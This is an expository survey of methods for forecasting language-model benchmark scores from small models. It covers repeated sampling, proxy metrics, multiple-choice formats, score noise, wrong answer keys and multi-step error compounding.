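*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called PassUntil. The tester keeps sampling answers until the model has passed a set number of times, then divides the passes by the attempts. In principle, this can measure any success rate, however small, but in practice the budget sets a limit. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the team forecast its performance on code generation with an error of 0.05%. This result covers one model and one kind of task, so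 other forecasts may be less accurate. The team also found that, even with this finer measurement, some curves rose faster and faster with scale and didn't fit the standard scaling law.

Success rates too low to measure were also the reason OpenAI left the hardest programming problems out of its GPT-4 forecast.

Repeated sampling works best when a computer can check answers quickly, as it can for short programs. Getting ten successes takes about 1,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and about 10 million if it succeeds once in a million. If each attempt takes hours or needs an expert to judge it, even 1,000 attempts may be too many. Repeated sampling does little for multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options already succeeds a quarter of the time, and extra attempts only measure that guessing rate more precisely.

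### Measuring a model against an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this idea to get a signal from weak models. The tester gives the model a solution written by a human or a stronger model and measures how well the model predicts each next token. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

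The researchers defined ten statistics for each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely and how uncertain the model's prediction was. They combined each statistic with each of eight ways of weighting the tokens, for example giving rare tokens more weight, to produce 80 candidate measures.

The score forecasts projected one 7-billion-parameter model further along its own training run, using for each benchmark the measure that extrapolated best within the early part of the run. Their average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 points for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts directly from compute.

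The new method's advantage was uneven, and it had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On MMLU, it missed by 0.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the forecast from loss and 5.8 for the forecast from compute. But on ARC Easy it missed by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. Each error comes from a single final score, so some of the near-perfect forecasts, for all three methods, are probably luck.

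The method looks stronger for ranking. On the 25 text collections that Magnusson and colleagues compared, the best measure identified the better collection in more than 85% of pairs, using models with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter targets. Ranking by the small models' test scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The researchers also ranked 18 finished models from different families on six hard reasoning tests. On tests it had not been fitted to, a combination of their measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' scores, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

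Neither result is a forecast of a score from a ladder of small models, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* leaves open whether the same pattern holds across model sizes. The best measure also varied by use, so a developer can't pick one in advance and rely on it everywhere.

### The same question in two formats

Testers can put a multiple-choice question to a model in two ways:

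| | Cloze format | Lettered format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? A. Iron B. Mercury C. Copper D. Zinc. Answer: |
| Continuations the tester compares | Iron, Mercury, Copper, Zinc | A, B, C, D |
| Right answer | Mercury | B |

In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question but not the answer options. The tester measures the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Longer options tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testers usually adjust for length.

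The adjustment can change the score a great deal. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) tested GPT-3 on OpenBookQA. It scored 35% with raw probabilities, 47% after correcting for length, and 57% when each option's probability was instead divided by its probability without the question. The lettered format gave 41%. But Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, scored 83% with the lettered format and at most 66% with cloze scoring.

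To answer in the lettered format, a model has to work out the answer and also connect it to the right letter. Robinson and colleagues call this second skill symbol binding. They tested it by changing the order of the options. In one example, GPT-3 chose A when it stood for pizza, and chose A again when they rearranged the list so that A stood for French beans.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated the skill of answering multiple-choice questions by using questions that need no outside knowledge. The prompt tells the model that corn is yellow and asks what colour corn is. Every model they tested could name the colour every time, but some did badly when the prompt listed four colours by letter, so their failure could only have come from the format.

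The skill can also appear suddenly. Wiegreffe's team tested saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that its score on the lettered colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At that point the model still did poorly on harder tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU. The gap between its internal scores for the right and wrong letters kept widening after accuracy levelled off, so here too accuracy did not reflect all of the progress.

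### How large a model must be to choose letters

Models don't all learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter at the same size. In 2022, Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was hardly more consistent than chance when they reordered the options. But consistency did not depend on size alone. The 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 was less consistent than the slightly smaller GPT-3, and versions of GPT-3 with further training on code or human preferences were much more consistent than GPT-3 itself.

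Some recent models can answer lettered multiple-choice questions at a far smaller size. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared the lettered and cloze formats in eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. On ARC Easy, models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.1 billion parameters fell to chance in the lettered format. Four others, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, did better with letters than with cloze. Within the SmolLM2 family, the 135-million and 360-million versions failed and the 1.7-billion version succeeded, so scale seems to help when models are otherwise similar. But a 0.5-billion model succeeded where a 1.1-billion model from another family failed, which shows that training matters too. Practice on the test's format may explain part of the difference.

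A model without the skill can get a misleading score that depends on the order of the answers. On HaluEval, a test in which the model chooses between a correct and a made-up answer, the 135-million-parameter model scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. In the cloze format it scored 47.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Ladder models are often in this size range, as those of Bhagia's team were. In the lettered format, such models may all guess even if they know some of the answers, which leaves the forecaster no trend to extend. That may be why the team saw an abrupt climb on lettered MMLU, while its accurate MMLU forecasts used the cloze format.

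The format might also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on the exam questions, if their prompts used letters. It can't explain all of it, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt, improved from the start in their experiments, while scores on GSM8K, which has no options to choose from, stayed flat until the models reached the same loss.

### Which format suits which task

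Using the cloze format everywhere would avoid the problem with letters, but it would badly underestimate larger models on some tests. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in both formats, without worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the models' average scores.

| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
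| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The lettered format works better for ordinary exam questions, because many of them only make sense when the options are visible. For example, a model can't sensibly score "none of the above" as a continuation unless the prompt includes the other options. The cloze format works better when the task is to continue a passage, which is close to what models do in pretraining. On HellaSwag, models average only about 9 points above chance in the lettered format, but the same models score about 71% in the cloze format.

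Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps between formats, but the worse format often still scored lower even with ten examples. Lee's team also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. This improved scores when the training data showed which format the models had done better with, but human-written rules about question wording didn't reliably help.

The cloze format gives more signal from small models on MMLU and ARC, but the developer may plan to report the large model's lettered score, which could be more than 20 points higher than its cloze score. Even an accurate cloze forecast can therefore be a poor guide to the lettered score. To forecast both, the developer needs to measure how the two scores are related in models that can already choose letters.

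### What a better metric leaves unsolved

Changing the metric makes a capability easier to predict from small models when those models are already improving but the usual score doesn't show it. Partial credit reveals the improvement in arithmetic, repeated sampling reveals it when successes are rare, and the cloze format reveals it on multiple-choice questions when models can identify the right answer but not its letter.

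If small models make no progress by any available measure, the curve stays flat even with a finer metric. This happened on the exam questions in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Someone may yet find a measure that detects earlier progress, but the existence of such measures for other tasks doesn't guarantee it.

A smooth metric can also rise without the model getting better at the task. The probability of the right answer's text may increase because the model has become better at predicting the subject's vocabulary, which makes the wrong answers more likely too. Before relying on a smooth metric, a forecaster needs to check that models that score higher on it also do better at the task.

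Even a good smooth metric may not measure what the user cares about. If one digit of an account number is wrong, a payment doesn't reach the right person, even if all the other digits are right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. Someone who needs the whole answer to be right has to convert the smooth forecast back into an all-or-nothing score, and the conversion magnifies errors.

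Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will get each digit right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 93%. If errors were independent, the predicted score for getting a whole five-digit answer right would be 77% and the actual score 70%. For a twenty-digit answer, the prediction would be 36% and the actual score 23%. The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Real errors aren't independent, so the forecaster also needs data from models that sometimes get the whole answer right. When every small model fails, those data are missing, although repeated sampling can sometimes supply them.

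## Wrong answer keys, small test sets and unstable scores

Even with a suitable scoring rule, a benchmark score only estimates how well a model does a task. Scores scatter around the true curve if the test has too few questions or if the score changes from one saved version of the model to the next. Adding questions or averaging more scores can reduce this scatter. Wrong answers in the key lower the scores of strong models every time, so averaging doesn't correct for them.

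### Test size

The standard error of a score is the typical gap between that score and the one the model would get on unlimited similar questions. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions and p is the share the model gets right. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions, and about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

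Forecasts are less affected than these figures suggest, because the ladder models and the large model answer the same questions. If a test's 500 questions happen to be easy, every model scores too high and the curve still fits. But chance also affects how each model answers borderline questions. Bhagia and colleagues measured the accuracy of their largest ladder model over its last ten saved versions and found a standard deviation of about 1 point on OpenBookQA and 0.1 points on MMLU. If the large model's score varies in the same way, even a perfect curve will often miss it by a point or so on a small test.

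Adding questions doesn't help much if a model's answers all shift together. A model that can't answer BoolQ's yes/no questions may still lean towards "yes" or "no". If "yes" is right 60% of the time, a model that switches from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" drops from 60% to 40%. Among the ten tasks that Bhagia's team measured, accuracy varied most on BoolQ, by 1.9 points. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes how the developers dropped BoolQ because of this switching. They also replaced 1,000-question samples of other tests with the full sets where they could.

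### Checkpoint noise and forecast errors

Checkpoint noise is the variation in a model's results between versions saved late in training. Bhagia and colleagues found that tasks with more checkpoint noise in their loss tended to have larger errors in the accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter target model, with a correlation of 0.82.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.82 correlation covers only the step from the target's actual loss to its score. For the complete forecast, from model size and training data to score, the correlation across the same ten tasks is about 0.32. The 0.82 also depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, it falls to about 0.33.

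Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested the idea on 30 benchmarks. They used Bhagia's ladder to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast errors and the noise in scores over that model's last 30 saved versions. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because both quantities are percentages of the score, so a low score makes both larger. The noise was also measured on the target model itself, so it can help explain forecast errors only after the target has been trained.

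One accurate forecast is weaker evidence when scores are noisy. The forecasts for MMLU, Social IQa, TriviaQA and a set of Python problems all missed by about 2 to 3%, but the target model's scores were much steadier on some of these tests than on others. If a score moves by 3% between saved versions of the model, a forecast error of only 2% may be luck.

Scores also change if developers train the same model again with different random starting values or a different order of data. Repeating a large run to measure this variation would cost too much. Heineman's team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each and found that benchmarks with more variation between runs also had more checkpoint noise. A developer can therefore roughly estimate both from a single run.

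### Signal, noise and rankings

If a developer only wants to know which of two training recipes is better, noise matters less when the recipes give very different scores. Heineman and colleagues therefore compare two quantities:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained with similar compute
- noise = standard deviation / average score, across the last few saved versions of one model

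Suppose models trained on different text score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%, and each model's score varies by 0.5 points between saved versions. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22, and the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the scores varied by 2 points, the ratio would be 5, and many models with similar scores could change rank by chance.

The team tested this ratio on the models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 collections of text. Rankings of the collections based on small models, with 60 million to 750 million parameters, were more accurate on benchmarks with a higher ratio. The correlation between the ratio and ranking accuracy was 0.79, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted that accuracy well.

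The table shows the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models, how often 150-million-parameter models put a pair of 1-billion-parameter models in the right order, and the relative error in forecasting the 13-billion-parameter model. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the ordinary score first, then for task loss.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs ranked correctly | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
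| ARC Easy | 21.0 / 64.6 | 93% / 93% | 5.3% / 0.8% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 / 14.9 | 74% / 95% | 1.4% / 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 / 35.9 | 89% / 92% | 4.3% / 0.4% |
| PIQA | 4.2 / 8.8 | 73% / 73% | 0.5% / 1.3% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 / 29.0 | 60% / 62% | 7.6% / 27.8% |
| MBPP (Python problems) | 2.0 / 41.8 | 68% / 95% | 23.6% / 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 / 7.0 | 46% / 77% | 38.6% / 5.9% |

The size of the differences between models, relative to noise, helps explain why ARC Easy gives reliable rankings but poor score forecasts, while HellaSwag does the reverse. HellaSwag scores are very steady, but small models trained on different text score almost the same, so even slight noise can change their order. On ARC Easy, the differences between models are large compared with the noise, which makes rankings reliable. A score forecast also depends on the fitted curve extrapolating correctly, so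 it can still be poor.

SQuAD is an exception because it has a high ratio but poor rankings. On GSM8K, ranking small models by score was slightly worse than chance. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which smaller models' results were much noisier and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

### Three ways to reduce noise

A developer can drop the noisy parts of a test. Heineman's team sorted MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the 16 with the highest ratios ranked models 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the whole test. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, six topics were 5 points more accurate than the full set. Dropping noisy subjects works well for choosing between recipes, but predicting the large model's MMLU score still requires a forecast for all 57.

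Averaging a model's results over its last few saved versions takes almost no extra compute. It raised ranking accuracy for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3% and reduced forecast errors on 20 of the 30. In forecasts of task loss, the error on GSM8K fell from 7.5% to 3.9%, but the errors on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge stayed at 5.1% and 8.4%. Those two errors probably come from the shape of the fitted curve, which averaging can't fix. Averaging over repeated training runs takes more compute but can help a great deal. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the mean error of the GSM8K forecasts was 10.2 points with one run at each compute level and 3.3 points with the average of all available runs.

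Replacing the score with task loss made the largest difference. It improved rankings on 90% of the benchmarks and reduced forecast errors on 73%. However, the error on SQuAD rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. This method also forecasts the loss, so a developer who needs a score still has to convert the result.

### How common wrong keys are

Auditors have found flawed questions in many widely used benchmarks. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen older tests to make "platinum benchmarks". They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) covers MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. *Jais 3* (2026),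 a report on a model built mainly for Arabic, covers 69,168 Arabic test questions.

Other audits looked at much harder tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. In *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI (2026) examined a test in which models repair real software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction of FrontierMath, a collection of exceptionally hard maths problems.

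| Benchmark | Share of questions with errors |
|---|---|
| MMLU | about 6.5%, but 57% of the virology sample |
| GSM8K | 9% of 300 sampled questions |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 36% of 250 sampled questions |
| MGSM, English questions | 8.8% |
| Arabic benchmarks | 5.3% overall, from 0.6% to 18.2% by benchmark |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46% revised, another 28% uncertain |
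| FrontierMath | 42% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because auditors count different things as errors. Some keys are wrong, some questions are ambiguous or have more than one right answer, and some of the revised items in Humanity's Last Exam had faults only in the worked solution. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also counts grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". It identifies flawed questions in GSM8K that Vendrow's team had missed.

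*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in later benchmarks back to GSM8K and other sources, with some errors repeated across many variants of the same question. By contrast, two of the three logic tests that Vendrow and colleagues checked had no errors, because a program had generated the questions and answers.

### How wrong keys lower the ceiling

If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong and a perfect model never matches them, it scores 94%. The curve flattens there, so a forecaster who assumes it will approach 100% will overshoot.

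This barely shows in small models' scores. On a four-option test, a model that guesses is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one, so wrong keys don't change its score. Wrong keys lower the score more as the model improves. The table uses the made-up test from the explanation of two-step prediction. It assumes that 6% of the keys are wrong and that when a model makes a mistake, it picks each of the three other options equally often. The forecast comes from a curve with a 100% ceiling, fitted to the measured scores of the ladder models in the first two rows.

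| Task loss | Score with a correct key | Measured score | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31.2% | 30.7% | used in the fit |
| 1.1 | 35.6% | 34.8% | used in the fit |
| 0.7 | 73.4% | 69.6% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 93.8% | 88.3% | 92.9% |
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 92.2% | 97.7% |

The wrong keys lower the ladder models' scores by less than 1 point, which is too little to detect through the noise on most tests. But the forecast is nearly 2 points too high at a loss of 0.7 and more than 5 points too high at 0.2. Averaging more saved versions or adding questions with the same error rate wouldn't help, because the same share of keys would still be wrong.

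Several forecasting methods assume a ceiling of 100% or bias the fit towards one. Krajewski's one-step formula approaches a perfect score as compute grows. Bhagia's team added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the fit stable on noisy tasks. The formula in *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates the ceiling from the data, which is safer in principle, but no formula can find the ceiling reliably if all the scores are near the bottom of the curve.

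Subtracting the share of flawed questions from 100% can also put the ceiling too low, because models can match the key on flawed questions. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in 27 of the 300 questions from GSM8K, which would put the ceiling at 91%, but the practical ceiling was closer to 98%. The models they tested averaged about 10 errors on the original questions and about 5 after the cleaning, so they must have matched the key on most of the flawed questions, probably because many were ambiguous and the key gave the most natural reading. Models may also have memorised some wrong keys, as Gema and colleagues suspect for law and formal logic, where several models did as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones.

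### Wrong keys on hard questions

Wrong keys are harder to detect from small models if they are mostly on hard questions. Suppose the same 6% of keys are wrong, but all of them are for the hardest 20% of questions, and models learn to answer the easier questions first. A model's score is accurate until it reaches 80%, and after that the model can gain only 14 of the remaining 20 points. A ladder whose best model scores 70% would show no sign of the problem, even with perfectly steady scores.

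There is good evidence that errors are concentrated in the questions strong models fail. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam questions. On 94 questions, all twelve models were marked wrong and at least eight gave the same answer. The auditor upheld an objection to the question or key in 59 of these. Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On those questions, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after. Their scores on the whole test rose by about 8 to 11.5 points.

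Part of this pattern comes from the way auditors search. Vendrow's team inspected only questions that a model had missed. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. Neither method would find many errors among questions that models get right. The medical audit included some questions that every model had solved, but its auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and might share other models' misconceptions. A wrong key also makes a question look hard, since a model that answers it correctly gets no credit. Whether a question is hard or only looks hard because of its key makes no difference to a forecaster, because the lost points are at the top of the curve either way.

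Models have come close to such a ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and the same rise over the next six months would have passed the ceiling. This was a trend across successive frontier models, not a ladder forecast.

Nobody appears to have measured directly how wrong answer keys affect extrapolation from small models. A researcher could fit the same ladder to scores from the original key and again to scores from a corrected one, then compare both forecasts with the large model's scores. For now, the overshoot is an inference from the arithmetic and the audits. The closest evidence comes from Heineman and colleagues. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of questions, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest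 signal-to-noise ratios. Chance would give about 7, so the link is weak.

Wrong keys seem to do less harm to rankings. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed the scores of all seven models but not their order. Removing 125 flagged questions from the medical exams raised all twelve models' scores by 2 to 3 points, and the only change in ranking was that two tied models separated. Gema and colleagues report larger ranking changes in MMLU's worst subjects. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 moved from 16th place to joint first when they counted only sound questions. But the sample had only 43 sound questions, and first place was just one question ahead of fifth.

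## Tasks made of many steps

The rule for getting every digit of a sum right applies to any task in which a single mistake ruins the result. If a task takes k steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, however it did on the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. Small differences in p then become large differences in the final score:

| Success per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
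|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 60.5% |

### How a smooth curve becomes a steep one

If a model's error rate on each step halves whenever training compute rises tenfold, its score on a single step improves gradually, but its score on a 50-step task seems to jump suddenly.

| Relative compute | Errors per step | Score, 1 step | Score, 10 steps | Score, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
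| 1 | 20% | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

A forecaster who has only the first two models and only the 50-step test sees two scores near zero. If the forecaster can measure single steps, they see the error rate fall from 20% to 10%. Extending that trend gives a 1.25% error rate per step for the largest model, which correctly predicts its 50-step score of 0.9875^50, or 53%.

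Taking logarithms shows why this works. The negative logarithm of the score is k times the negative logarithm of p, or roughly k times the error rate when errors are rare. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, so does the negative logarithm of the score, with the same exponent and a constant k times as large. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability and the one-step formula of Krajewski and colleagues both have this form. Having many steps therefore doesn't make a task unpredictable by itself, but predicting the score requires a more precise estimate of p, because the effect of a small error in p grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of digits.

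In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 7 steps at p = 90%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. The increase from 69 to 693 steps comes from a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on a single-step test, which measurement error can easily hide. If 1% of the answers in the test's key are wrong, a model that is right 99.9% of the time scores about 98.9%, and the formula then gives 63 steps instead of 693.

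### Unequal steps and corrected mistakes

Steps are rarely equally hard. Suppose a model gets nine steps of a ten-step task right 99% of the time each, and the remaining step right 20% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 91%. If every step had that rate, the model would complete the task 39% of the time, but it actually completes it 18% of the time. Making the nine easy steps perfect would raise that only to 20%. A forecaster therefore needs a separate trend for the hardest step, because a forecast based on the average over steps will be too optimistic.

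Differences in difficulty between problems, by contrast, raise the score above what the average accuracy per step suggests. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half. The average is again about 90%, which suggests a score of 35% on ten-step problems, but the actual score is 55% because all the errors fall in the harder half and the model solves every easy problem.

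Models can also correct their mistakes. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple analysis that allows for this. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability ε, and a model that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. Over many steps, the chance of being on track approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With ε = 1% and no recovery, a model succeeds on 50 steps 60.5% of the time and on 500 steps less than 1% of the time. With a 4% chance of recovery at each step, the figures are about 82% and 80%. Dziri's team assumed that recovery happens by luck and is therefore very rare, which implied that models would almost always fail at long tasks.

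Multiplying the success rates of the steps also gives the wrong answer when the model gets repeated attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a two-part task in which a model solves each part half the time. If the model gets two attempts at each part separately, it solves both with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. If it gets two attempts at the whole task, it has to solve both parts in the same attempt, and the probability falls to 44%. The rates to multiply are therefore those for single attempts.

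### Tests that change only the number of steps

*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) hypothesizes that ideal reasoning models follow p^k, which it writes in the equivalent form e^(−λk). Experiments that vary a task's length while holding its content fixed can test how well real models follow it.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, did this for lengths of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials at each length. They tested five older models, none specialised for reasoning. In one task, the model had to track seven variables through a series of updates. In another, it had to rotate and rearrange a grid of nine cells. They estimated one value of p for each model and task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, p was 98.7% on the variables and 92.9% on the grid, which implies the predicted scores below.

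| Steps | Variables, p^k | Variables, actual | Grid, p^k | Grid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 98% | 69% | 58% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% | 48% | 25% |
| 25 | 72% | 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 50 | 52% | 55% | 3% | 10% |

The formula works well for the variables. The team reports that it also fits the grid well, but this model's score there drops faster than p^k and then levels off. A mixture of easy and hard sequences would produce that shape. Lucky answers may also contribute, because 21% of the model's correct answers on the grid followed a wrong intermediate step.

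The third task was much harder. It described alliances and rivalries among ten agents, and after each change the model had to work out every relationship that followed from it. The best score was 35% at five steps and 5% at ten. Each step contains many smaller ones, so the step count badly understates the work.

For the same reason, step counts don't rank different tasks by difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that three reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but consistently failed river-crossing puzzles that take about 10. Within each puzzle type, accuracy fell as the number of moves rose. *Composition Collapse* (2026) covers questions that chain together facts a model already knows, and reports that among chains of equal length, changing the question's structure moved the failure rate by up to 66 percentage points.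 So a value of p measured on one kind of task is of little use for another.

Sinha and colleagues compared model sizes within a family, which is closer to a ladder. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or recall anything, and all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would still have been at 86%.

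Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. First-turn accuracy therefore predicted performance on the whole task poorly, although larger models did last for many more turns. The team didn't fit a scaling law because it had at most four sizes from any one family.

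Accuracy sometimes drops sharply beyond a certain number of steps instead of declining gradually. *SanSi* (2026) includes a test in which five people swap objects in pairs and the model has to say who ends up with a particular object. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. It stayed above 75% accuracy only up to three relevant swaps, although its training examples had up to eight. On a second task, longer training raised the limit from three steps to five, but accuracy on chains longer than any in training stayed at chance. A looped model, which can repeat its internal computation before answering, reached 3 steps on the second task after one loop and 11 after four. A single-pass model may not have enough computation for the later steps, in which case its accuracy on short chains doesn't predict its accuracy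 on long ones.

### Multiplication, puzzles and reasoning models

In the best-known early study of multi-step failure, Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a computation graph, in which each node is an intermediate result and the links show which earlier results it uses. Multiplying 7 by 49, for example, becomes a small network of one-digit products, carries and sums. They tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On larger problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

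The team then finetuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same result. In the models' written working, steps were more often wrong because they relied on an earlier error than because of a new one, which is how errors compound under p^k.

On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82% of the correct final answers followed at least one error in the working. Correct answers were also more common when the training data contained the same partial computations. Dziri's team concluded that the models mostly matched patterns from their training data, and that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, might be inherently limited on multi-step tasks.

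The second conclusion does not hold for later models. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason before answering, managed more than 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Earlier mistakes in the record no longer made these reasoning models more likely to err. The formula is consistent with these results, because it allows very long tasks when errors are rare enough or models can fix them. But a forecaster who had measured p in models without reasoning would have underestimated how many steps later models could complete by a factor of hundreds, because later training changed p.

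### When every part works and the whole fails

The simplest test of the product rule joins two questions. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) describes pairs of grade-school maths problems in which the answer to the first is a number in the second. If a model solves 90% of the first questions and 80% of the second, it should solve about 72% of the pairs. Cheaper models did about as well as their larger counterparts on ordinary questions but much worse on the pairs. The shortfall from the product rule may therefore shrink as models grow, in which case a ladder forecast that assumes a constant shortfall would be too low.

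The gap also appears in newer models. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tests models on tasks that combine one commonsense step with one arithmetic step. In about three-quarters of failures, the model could do both steps separately. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others, while people did about as well on the combined task as on its parts.

In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models solved every intermediate milestone of a maths problem but missed the full problem in 33% to 48% of cases. The range fell to between 24% and 37% once the researchers removed answers that the grader had wrongly rejected. They also took 18 clear failures and gave a different model, Qwen3-8B, the milestone answers and a plan. It solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. Keeping track of the plan and the intermediate results may therefore be a separate skill, which would make it an extra step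 missing from the formula's count.

### Skills that combine multiplicatively

In the cases so far, even weak models had some chance of getting each step right. If small models entirely lack a skill the task needs, there is no p to extrapolate. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues built a simple case with image generators in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training images covered only four of the eight combinations, a starting one and the three that differed from it in one property. They then asked for combinations the model had never seen, such as a small blue triangle.

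Each image's score was the product of the probabilities that its shape, its colour and its size were right. For the small blue triangle, which differs from the starting combination in all three properties, the score stayed low and then jumped at around the 40th pass through the training data. The average of the three probabilities rose much more smoothly. The model learned shape and size early, but it kept producing red objects until late in training.

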